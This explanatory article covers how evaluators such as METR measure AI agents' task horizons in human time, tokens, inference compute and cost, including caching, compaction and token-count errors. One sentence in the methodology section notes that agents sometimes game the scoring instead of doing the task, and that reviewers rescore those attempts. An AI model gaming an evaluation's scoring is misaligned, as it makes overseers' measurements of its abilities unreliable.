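# Measuring an AI agent's task horizon by tokens, inference compute and cost

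## Task horizons, tokens and inference budgets

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Its task horizon is the length of task it can complete, which evaluators usually state as the working time a skilled person would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. Evaluators can also measure an agent's work by how much text it reads or writes, or by how much computing power or money its run uses. The best-known figures in human time come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

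### An agent at work on a coding task

One of METR's test tasks is to write a Python script that converts data in JSON, a common text format for structured data, from one layout to another. The agent has to infer the conversion rules from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives 56 minutes as the time a skilled person needs for the task.

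A run might start with the model receiving the instructions and a description of its tools, including a command line. The model writes a command that lists the files. A program around the model executes the command, adds the output to the record of the run and calls the model again with the longer record. The model opens some of the example files, works out most of the rules, writes a first version of the script and runs it. The dates come out in the wrong format, so the model edits the script, runs it again, compares the result with the examples and submits. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to contain whatever the model needs to know about the run so far.

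The program that runs this loop, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and decides what stays in the model's context. METR staff try a new model on a small development set of tasks and choose a scaffold for it, either a research one such as ReAct or a commercial product such as Claude Code, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The software around the model can affect the score. When METR moved to new evaluation software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old setup, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

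Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include any reasoning it writes before acting. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When a long run outgrows it, the scaffold has to drop or shorten something. The scaffold sends the record of the run again at every call, so a file the agent opened once counts as input many times. This is one of several reasons the same run can yield very different token totals.

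Evaluators also set a token budget, which is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt. When the agent reaches it, the scaffold stops the run, whether or not the script works.

### Human time as the measure of a task

To measure how long tasks take people, METR contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. It asks them to finish the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these timed attempts, called baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no baselines.

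Next, the agent attempts every task about eight times in the original study and six times in METR's current procedure. A program scores the attempts. If a task has a graded score, an attempt counts as a success when it meets a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

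The last step is to fit, for each agent, an S-shaped logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time for the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* and *b* are the values that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e^{-b}$. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original software suite, which means each doubling cuts the odds by about 45%.

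An agent with *h* = 2 hours and *b* = 0.6 succeeds at a 30-minute task, two doublings shorter than its horizon, with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. For an 8-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, the probability falls to about 23%. On the same curve, the agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This fits the measurements by Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

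The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR reports that on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a human is therefore a fairly rough guide to whether an agent will complete it.

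The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and the curve was close to linear elsewhere. They interpret this to mean that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

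The horizon does not measure how long the agent runs. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and having less to look up. It does not publish exact running times, which vary greatly with the setup and the company serving the model. A series of short tasks also does not count as a long one. On METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

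A task's measured length also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are new to the task, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" may therefore take someone who knows the project twenty minutes or less.

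### How long the horizons are now

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds on METR's tasks. By early 2025 o3 had reached 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days over the whole period. Using a larger suite of 228 tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest figures, from a revised task suite, on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including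 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

The earlier suite could not have supported such a figure. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, evaluators need both tasks an agent can do and tasks it cannot do to locate its horizon, and by early 2026 they were running out of tasks that agents could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the larger suite were rated at eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. This shortage made the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise.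 Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the number literally.

Longer tasks ease the ceiling problem, but it is harder to know how long humans take to complete them, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This uncertainty affects individual agents' horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's.

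All of this concerns work that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that in the November update METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The writer Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published on real tasks. According to Faisal's summary of the comparison, real-world horizons at an 80% success rate were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from the chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

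### Tokens, compute and money as alternatives

Instead of human hours, an evaluator can count the context tokens an agent processed (its input tokens, counted again at every call) or the output tokens it wrote. The evaluator can also measure inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model, or the cost of that compute.

Much of the appeal of these counts is that they don't need a human baseline. Timing one expert on a week-long task means paying that expert for a week, and a fair average requires several experts, some of whom will fail the task. METR increasingly relies on estimated times, which shows how hard it is to keep collecting baselines. Providers already count tokens for billing, so an evaluator gets a count for every run, including failed ones, at no extra expense.

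Tokens and compute also affect cost, which a horizon measured in human time leaves out. Two agents can have the same two-hour horizon even if one costs fifty times as much to run as the other. METR suggests that in some domains an agent's speed, or the productivity it adds, may matter more economically than its horizon, and that measuring either will require tracking the cost and speed of inference.

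People who use agents for a living already describe them in terms of tokens and cost. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review in a newsletter for AI engineers, reports on more than 20 billion tokens of use, credits the agent with staying coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread, and gives its price in the headline as under $6 an hour. These figures are useful to a buyer, but they don't establish how hard the work was. For example, searching for a few facts in a ten-million-word text uses an enormous number of input tokens, but METR would not count it as a long task because it splits easily into independent pieces.

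### Tokens used, required and allowed

A phrase such as "a million-token task" can refer to the tokens a run used, the tokens the task requires, or the tokens the evaluator allowed.

Suppose an agent attempts the JSON conversion three times, with a budget of one million tokens per attempt, input and output together. The first run produces a working script after 150,000 tokens. The second makes a mistake, recovers and succeeds after 400,000. The third repeats itself without making progress until the scaffold stops it at one million. The logs show how many tokens each run used, but not how many the task requires. The best evidence for that is the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and even that gives only an upper limit, since a better agent might have needed 60,000. The failed run's total is not evidence of the task's length, because it depends on where the evaluator set the budget.

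The token count of a failed run can overstate or understate what a task requires. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and sorted them by cause. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating actions that had already failed, which uses more tokens without making progress. Of 32 failures by the later model o1, only 2 came from such repetition, while 16 came from giving up too early, which can produce a small token count on a hard task. An average token count over all runs would reflect these behaviors as well as the demands of the tasks.

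The token budget also affects the human-time horizon. If the limit in the JSON example had been 300,000 tokens, the second run would have counted as a failure, and enough such failures would lower the fitted value of *h*. After a set of runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and for its original suite METR says it gave models enough inference compute for their performance to level off. Its published horizons are therefore meant to describe agents with ample budgets.

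## Counting the tokens and compute an agent uses

A budget of "one million tokens" can be large or small, depending on which tokens the evaluator counts. Because the scaffold keeps resending the record of the run, one way of counting can give a total two hundred times larger than another for the same run.

### The token counts of a 100-call run

Suppose every call begins with the same *P* tokens, which contain the instructions, the task and the descriptions of the tools. Each call then adds *d* tokens to the record, made up of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. The first call has an input of *P* tokens, the second *P* + *d*, the third *P* + 2*d*, and so on up to *P* + (*n* − 1)*d* for the last of *n* calls. Adding these up gives

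$$\text{total input tokens} = nP + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

In an example run of 100 calls, *P* is 10,000 and *d* is 2,000, of which the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500. The model writes 50,000 output tokens over the run. The last call has an input of 10,000 + 99 × 2,000 = 208,000 tokens. This is the run's peak context, the most text the model handles at once. The total input is 10.9 million tokens, with 1 million for the repeated prefix and 9.9 million for the growing record. On average, the model reads each of the 208,000 distinct tokens about 52 times.

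If the agent needs 200 calls, its output doubles to 100,000 tokens and its peak context roughly doubles to 408,000, but its total input nearly quadruples, to 41.8 million. If it did the original work in 50 calls that each added 4,000 tokens, its total input would be 5.4 million, about half the original total. These figures apply only if the scaffold keeps the whole record, without replacing any of it with a summary (compaction).

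Real agents don't add the same amount at every call. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) generalize the formula as part of a system for forecasting token use. They divide a run into segments. If segment A adds $g_A$ tokens to the context and the next segment, B, has $n_B$ calls, A's additions add $n_B \times g_A$ input tokens during B, because each call in B rereads them. In the 100-call example, the first 50 calls use 2.95 million input tokens and the last 50 use 7.95 million, even though the agent does the same amount in each half. The difference is the 100,000 tokens added in the first half, multiplied by the 50 calls in the second. For the same reason, opening a 20,000-token file adds 1.8 million input tokens if 90 calls follow, but only 200,000 if ten do.

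### Cached tokens, hidden reasoning and parallel attempts

Providers avoid much of the repeated work by caching. They store the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when a later call starts with the same tokens. In the example, each call repeats the previous input and adds 2,000 tokens. At best, the provider processes only 208,000 input tokens from scratch and reads the other 10.7 million (98%) from the cache, usually charging less for them.

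Caching doesn't always work this well. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache covers the tool descriptions, the system instructions and the messages, in that order, and by default it expires five minutes after its last use. A scaffold that changes a tool description halfway through a run, or waits ten minutes for a test suite to finish, can therefore make the provider process the whole record again. Cached tokens still take up room in the context window, so caching lowers the cost of a run without lowering its peak context.

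Output token counts include text that the evaluator may never see. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Users cannot read these tokens, but they occupy the context window and OpenAI bills them as output. If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then writes a 300-token answer, the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, according to an answer on the company's developer forum (*How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*).

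Reasoning also adds to the input count when later calls include it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry available reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation into later ones by default, while its older models leave it out. Suppose 400 of the 500 tokens the model writes at each call in the example are reasoning, and later calls omit them. Then *d* falls to 1,600 and the total input falls to 8.9 million tokens, although the agent takes the same actions.

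Token counts are also hard to compare across companies because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* lists the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695 tokens and advises users to get exact counts with the tokenizer of the model they plan to use. If another company's tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more pieces, that company's agent will appear to use 20% more tokens for identical work. An evaluator with full logs can run all the text through one tokenizer or count characters instead. Neither method works for hidden reasoning, for which the provider's count is usually the only one available.

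Some systems also make several attempts at once and keep the best. Eight parallel copies of the 100-call run would use 87.2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. The peak context would still be 208,000 tokens, and the user would wait about as long as for one run. An evaluator who counted only the winning attempt would report only an eighth of the total. OpenAI offers a "pro" mode that does more work before it answers, and bills for all of it. Parallel attempts can also make less use of the cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a cache entry becomes available only after the first response begins, so eight attempts that start together must each process the shared instructions from scratch, which adds to the cost.

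The table gives the main counts for the example, assuming a single attempt and perfect caching.

| Count | 100 calls | 200 calls | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, including reasoning | 50,000 | 100,000 | How much did the model have to write? |
| Peak context | 208,000 | 408,000 | Does the run fit in the context window? |
| Total input tokens | 10.9 million | 41.8 million | How much text did the model process, counting repeats? |
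| Uncached input tokens | 208,000 | 408,000 | How much text did the provider process from scratch? |

To work out cost or compute, an evaluator needs separate counts of output tokens, cached input tokens and uncached input tokens. Anyone setting a token budget should state which tokens it covers. A limit of one million tokens would stop this agent at its 28th call if it covered both input and output, but would allow 2,000 calls if it covered only output.

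### From tokens to compute

Engineers commonly estimate that a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Parameters are the numbers the model learned in training, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The two operations are multiplying the parameter by an intermediate value and adding the result to a running sum.

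Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, takes additional work that grows with the length of the context. For a standard design, the total is roughly

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 4Lws$$

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *L* the number of layers, *w* the width of each layer (how many numbers represent a token there) and *s* the number of tokens already in the context. Consider a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters in 80 layers of width 10,240. The first term is 200 billion operations per token, and attention adds as much again once the context reaches about 61,000 tokens. Many recent models use cheaper forms of attention, which moves that point further out.

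Ignoring attention, the 100-call run would take this model about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations without caching and about 5 × 10¹⁶ with perfect caching, more than a fortyfold difference. Two runs with the same total of 10.95 million tokens can therefore require very different amounts of computation. Cached tokens still add some computation, because every new token has to attend to them.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most of the leading models, because the developers do not disclose parameter counts. Evaluators usually measure cost instead. Providers charge different rates for output, uncached input and cached input, so tokens that take more work count for more in the total cost.

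Yan, Li and Liu (2026), in *AgentDecarbonizer*, used prices in this way to estimate the electricity and carbon emissions of agents. They started from a published estimate that a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens uses 33.8 watt-hours. OpenAI charges six times as much for output as for input, and they assumed that energy follows the same ratio:

$$10{,}000\,e + 1{,}500 \times 6e = 33.8 \text{ Wh}, \quad \text{so } e \approx 0.00178 \text{ Wh per input token}$$

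Yan and colleagues assume that a cached input token uses a tenth as much energy as an uncached one, based on their relative prices. With these figures, the 100-call run would use about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, compared with 19.9 without caching. They calculate that caching reduced emissions by 80.7% in their own tests, but this depends on the assumed price ratio, and they did not measure the electricity used.

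Prices also reflect profit margins and competition, and they can change while the computation stays the same. They may depend on context length too. OpenAI's *Pricing*, for example, lists GPT-6 Astra's long-context input at twice the normal rate. The dollar cost of a run is therefore only a rough guide to how much computation two companies' models performed.

### Where the tokens go in real runs

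Measured runs are much like the 100-call example. Yan and colleagues used the open-source agent system OpenClaw to run OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 60 tasks, ranging from summarizing papers to debugging code. Input made up 99.1% of all tokens, compared with 99.5% in the example, and 94.6% of the input came from the cache. Totals ranged from 52,000 tokens for a simple safety task to 8.4 million for a coding task that took 103 calls to the model. With the example's values for *P* and *d*, the formula gives 11.5 million input tokens for 103 calls, reasonably close to the measured total.

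The most detailed study of coding agents' token use is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* by Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026). Using the OpenHands scaffold, they ran each of eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

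Bai and colleagues divided each Claude Sonnet 4.5 run into setup, exploring the code, fixing the problem, checking the fix and finishing up. Exploring and fixing together took almost two thirds of the calls. In all five phases, rereading cached context used the most tokens and cost the most money, even though cached tokens are discounted. In one run that they followed call by call, the cost of rereading rose slowly and predictably. Sudden jumps in cost came when the agent brought in something new, for example by opening a file or running tests, or when it wrote a script or its final summary.

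When the same agent ran a task four times, its highest token total was about twice its lowest on average, and 30 times its lowest in the most extreme case. Tasks that used more tokens also varied more from run to run. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of how many tokens a particular task takes, although averages over hundreds of tasks are steadier.

Some models also consistently used more tokens than others. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. To check whether some models used more because they were attempting harder problems, Bai and colleagues looked separately at the 230 problems that every model solved and the 100 that every model failed. The models ranked much the same by token use in both groups. All of them tended to use more tokens on the problems they failed, but the increase was under half a million for GPT-5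 and GPT-5.2 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models cannot reliably recognize a hopeless task and stop.

Experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer correlated only weakly with token use (the rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

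### Forecasting a run's token use

Because token use varies this much, it would help to predict it before a run. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the code and estimate its own token use before attempting the problem. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, especially of input tokens, which ran into the millions. The prompt included a worked example with an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the estimates. When the researchers removed the example and retested two of the models, the estimates fell even further below actual use.

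For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task, whereas for GPT-5.2 it cost less than 6% as much as the task.

Ouyang and colleagues trained a small statistical model to make the forecasts instead. They collected 11,712 runs by six language models on 240 tasks in software engineering, web-style search, general knowledge and long documents. Their forecaster predicts how many calls remain and how much the context will grow, combines the two with the segment formula, and revises the result after every call.

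The forecasting method's average error was about 2% larger than that of the best rival before a run began, but about 28% smaller once calls had been completed. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts at the start were off by 144,000 tokens on average, a large error given that the median run used roughly 245,000 to 315,000 tokens, depending on the scaffold. During the run, the average error fell to 80,000. Some of that improvement came from having fewer tokens left to forecast, but the best rival's error fell only to 115,000.

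The researchers also replayed 288 recorded runs to see whether the forecasts could help decide when to stop an agent. Stopping based on the forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed token limit while letting the same number of runs reach their recorded end. The replay did not measure how many problems the agent would have solved, and a run can reach its end without solving the problem.

### Whether more tokens bring more success

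When Bai and colleagues ranked each agent's four runs on a problem by cost, the second-cheapest run was somewhat more likely to succeed than the cheapest, but the two most expensive were no more likely to succeed than the second-cheapest. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

A larger budget may still help. An agent that gets stuck keeps using tokens, so the runs that use the most tokens include a disproportionate number that had already gone wrong. To measure the effect of a larger budget, an evaluator has to vary the budget and compare the results.

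Comparisons between models show a similar pattern. *GABench* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 10,400 tasks that involve analyzing networks, such as the citations between papers. On tasks that asked for facts about a network, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 293,000 input tokens and DeepSeek-V4-pro about 35,000, yet DeepSeek-V4-pro had the highest overall success rate, at 37.7%.

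A token count describes a model and a scaffold together. The scaffold can matter as much as the model, and changing it alone can change the count by a factor of two or more. On machine-learning tasks, Tan and colleagues report that GLM-5-turbo averaged 61,400 input tokens and a 35% success rate with OpenClaw, and 15,800 input tokens and an 88% success rate with Claude Code. Ouyang and colleagues ran models on SWE-bench Verified with DeepSeek Harness and OpenHands, and found that neither scaffold consistently led to lower token use. Claude Opus 4.6 used a median of 258,000 tokens with DeepSeek Harness and 471,000 with OpenHands, and solved 42% and 54% of the problems respectively. Qwen3.8-27B used 526,000 tokens with DeepSeek Harness and 212,000 with OpenHands, and solved about 30% with each. These two scaffolds also ran on different operating systems, which may explain part of the difference.

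### How to spot a bad count

Some of the input counts in GABench look too low. On fact-finding tasks in networks with text attached, GLM-5-turbo made about 22 tool calls per task but used only about 21,700 input tokens, which is less than 1,000 per tool call. Unless the model made many tool calls at once, that is hardly enough for the instructions and tool descriptions, let alone a growing record of the task. The count probably leaves out cached tokens. If so, part of the fourfold gap between OpenClaw and Claude Code could come from how tokens were counted. Dividing total input by the number of model calls is a quick check, since the result should never be smaller than the fixed instructions and tool descriptions sent with each call.

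OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input total, while other providers list them separately. The *Usage* documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, gives a way to check a single call. If the input and output tokens add up to the reported total, the input figure already includes cached tokens. If they don't, the evaluator should add the tokens read from and written to the cache to the input figure.

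A usage count that leaves out cached tokens can be far too low. In *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, Mark_Lemay asked the makers of the coding tool Cursor about a mismatch between the tool's usage figures and the bill. The usage figures listed 7 input tokens, but according to a reply, this covered only tokens the cache had not handled. The same exchange had read 147,695 tokens from the cache and written 39,331 to it, so the total input was 187,033 tokens.

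For output, the evaluator can check that the reasoning tokens and the visible answer roughly add up to the total. Ben_B (2026), in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, described asking a GPT-5.6 model for a single chess move. The reported output was 466,818 tokens, although the usage figures included only 21,064 reasoning tokens and the answer was four characters long. Another user then set a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The model stopped at exactly 16,384 reasoning tokens, but the reported output was 273,250 tokens, so the model could not have written the extra tokens.

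The two users worked out that the counter seemed to add the running total again after each block of about 512 reasoning tokens. This produced the same kind of growing sum as the input formula, so the error got worse the longer the model reasoned. An OpenAI employee referred the reports to a specialist team.

Checking the count against the bill also helps, particularly for dollar figures. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the cost fields in its agent toolkit are estimates, which the software calculates from a stored price list. But a matching bill doesn't prove that a count is right. Ben_B's bill matched the inflated token count to a tenth of a cent, apparently because OpenAI had calculated the bill from the same faulty number.

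Listing the input tokens for every call in order, including cached tokens, also helps to check the log. The count should rise at each call by about as many tokens as the model and its tools have just added. If it stays nearly flat, the log probably omits cached tokens. An unexplained jump may mean the log is missing a call, such as a failed request that the scaffold retried. A sudden drop usually means the scaffold has removed or summarized part of the context.

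## How context management changes token counts

The 100-call run ends with a record of 208,000 tokens, too long for a model with a 200,000-token window. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now routinely shorten the record, often well before the window is full. The method they use can change the total token count severalfold, even when the agent takes the same steps.

### What scaffolds do as the context fills

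The most common method is compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the company's servers. When a call's input exceeds a threshold, 150,000 tokens by default, the model writes a summary of the state of the work, the next steps and anything it has learned. The server then drops everything before the summary, and the run continues. Some systems also keep the last few turns word for word. Peak context falls to roughly the threshold, and total input falls because later calls reread less. Output rises by the length of the summary, and the summarizing call rereads the long record once.

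A scaffold can also delete old tool results by a fixed rule, which Anthropic's *Context editing* calls tool result clearing. By default, Anthropic starts clearing at 100,000 input tokens and keeps the three most recent results. The record still lists the earlier tool calls, so the model can see that it opened a file but not what the file contained. Clearing can free a lot of space because tool results can take up most of the context. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that they made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in preliminary tests of the coding scaffold SWE-agent. Clearing lowers peak context and total input tokens, and it adds no output tokens unless the agent has to repeat a tool call to recover what it lost.

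Some agents write notes to files before the scaffold shortens the record. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), warns the model as it approaches the threshold so that it can save its decisions, discoveries and file paths, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Notes add output tokens when the agent writes them and input tokens when it reads them back, so they save tokens only if the scaffold then removes the text they replace.

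If the agent has kept good notes, the scaffold can discard the whole record and restart from the original instructions. Peak context stops growing at that point, but the agent has to work out where it left off. With a reset at call 60, the 100-call run uses 6.1 million input tokens if the agent resumes work immediately, and 8.3 million if it first uses 20 calls to reread its own files.

An agent can also hand parts of the task to sub-agents. The main agent writes instructions, and another copy of the model does the work in its own context and returns only a short report. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to work this way. Its main thread held about 8,000 tokens while the whole system processed more than 100,000. Sub-agents usually reduce total input tokens because none of them rereads the others' work, but the instructions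 and reports add output tokens.

### The 100-call run with a shorter record

Suppose the scaffold compacts the record at 130,000 tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used this threshold when testing models at several token budgets. Compaction leaves the 10,000-token prefix and a 10,000-token summary, for a total of 20,000 tokens.

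The first 60 calls use 4.14 million input tokens, as before, and bring the record to 130,000 tokens. The summarizing call reads all of it. The other 40 calls start at 20,000 tokens, end at 98,000 and use 2.36 million between them:

$$4.14 + 0.13 + 2.36 = 6.63 \text{ million input tokens}$$

Without compaction, the same 100 steps use 10.9 million. Output rises from 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

The table compares this with other ways of handling the same steps. With clearing, the scaffold removes tool results once, when the context reaches 130,000 tokens, and keeps the latest three. With notes, the agent writes 10,000 tokens of notes at the same point, then starts a fresh context and reads them. With sub-agents, the main agent delegates 20 steps to each of five sub-agents in turn. Each sub-agent receives 1,000 tokens of instructions and returns a 1,000-token report. All the figures assume perfect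 caching.

| Method | Peak context | Total input | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole record | 208,000 | 10.9 million | 208,000 | 50,000 |
| Compaction | 130,000 | 6.6 million | 218,000 | 60,000 |
| Clear old tool results | 128,000 | 7.5 million | 240,000 | 50,000 |
| Notes and a fresh start | 130,000 | 6.6 million | 218,000 | 60,000 |
| Five sub-agents | 49,000 | 3.1 million | 215,000 | about 60,000 |

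Total input varies by a factor of 3.5, although the agent does the same work each time. A task that takes 3 million input tokens may therefore be at least as long as one that takes 11 million. Uncached input varies by only about 15%, because it excludes most of the rereading.

This stability depends on cache reuse. Lindenbauer and colleagues point out that their summarizing calls could reuse almost none of the cache, because each call sent a new sequence of turns under a separate prompt. In the example, the same lack of reuse would raise uncached input under compaction from 218,000 to about 346,000 tokens.

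Clearing tool results too often can make a run cost more, even though it reduces total input. If the scaffold keeps only the latest ten tool results and removes one more at every call, total input falls to 4.9 million tokens. But each removal changes the record about 20,000 tokens from its end, and the provider must reprocess everything after that point, so uncached input rises to 1.8 million. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as uncached ones, the input costs about two thirds more than if the scaffold had removed nothing. Anthropic lets developers set a minimum amount to clear, so that the scaffold breaks the cache only when it frees enough space to be worthwhile.

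The scaffold can compact the record as often as the run requires. After the first compaction, every further 55 calls in the example use about 4.2 million input tokens, so the total grows in proportion to the number of calls rather than to its square. A run of 1,000 calls would compact 18 times and use about 76 million input tokens. If the same run kept the whole record, it would use about a billion input tokens and need a context of two million tokens.

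The context window therefore limits how much the model can read at once, but no longer limits the length of a run. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI said the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

### How performance changes as the context fills

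Developers also shorten the record because models often do worse with long ones, a problem known as context rot. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on difficult search questions. Accuracy fell sharply as the record grew. Long before the context window was full, the models started giving up or submitting wrong answers that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning.

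Hard questions also produce long records, which could explain some of this decline. But these failures were common even on questions that the model answered correctly in most attempts. Records were more likely to end this way if they were longer or contained more unsuccessful searching, and each pattern held among records that were similar on the other measure. Telling the models to keep searching made almost no difference.

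Adding irrelevant text separates length from difficulty more directly. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that some agents with context windows of up to a million tokens did much worse at 100,000 tokens of context. The tests included older models such as GPT-4.1-nano, so that figure may not apply to current ones.

Long runs can also fail for reasons other than the length of the record. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents on tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. With an ordinary record, each doubling of steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. Padding the record made agents do worse overall, but the odds fell at about the same rate. When the researchers limited the context, each doubling halved the odds. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, and that simply cutting the record short is likely to make it worse.

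These results are compatible with Xia and colleagues' if the effect of removing context depends on what the scaffold removes. A search agent can do better without a list of dead ends, whereas an agent partway through a chain of decisions may need a record of the earlier ones.

### Shorter records and longer runs

The table above assumes that the agent takes the same 100 steps no matter what the scaffold removes, but agents with shorter records often take more steps.

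On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, Xia and colleagues' Qwen3.5 agent answered 35.0% correctly and made about 22 tool calls per question when it kept its whole record in context. With a summary every time the context reached 32,000 tokens, it answered 46.6% correctly and made about 58 calls. With sub-agents, it answered 54.0% correctly and made about 57 calls. The share of runs in which it gave up or submitted an uncertain wrong answer fell from 53.4% to 2.4% with summaries, but 38% of the runs with summaries ended without an answer.

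Raising the threshold to 64,000 tokens cut tool calls to about 42 and left accuracy nearly the same, at 45.0%. Xia and colleagues therefore treat context management as a way to make an agent use more compute, because the agent keeps searching when it would otherwise have given up. They counted tool calls, not tokens, so their results do not show whether total input rose or fell.

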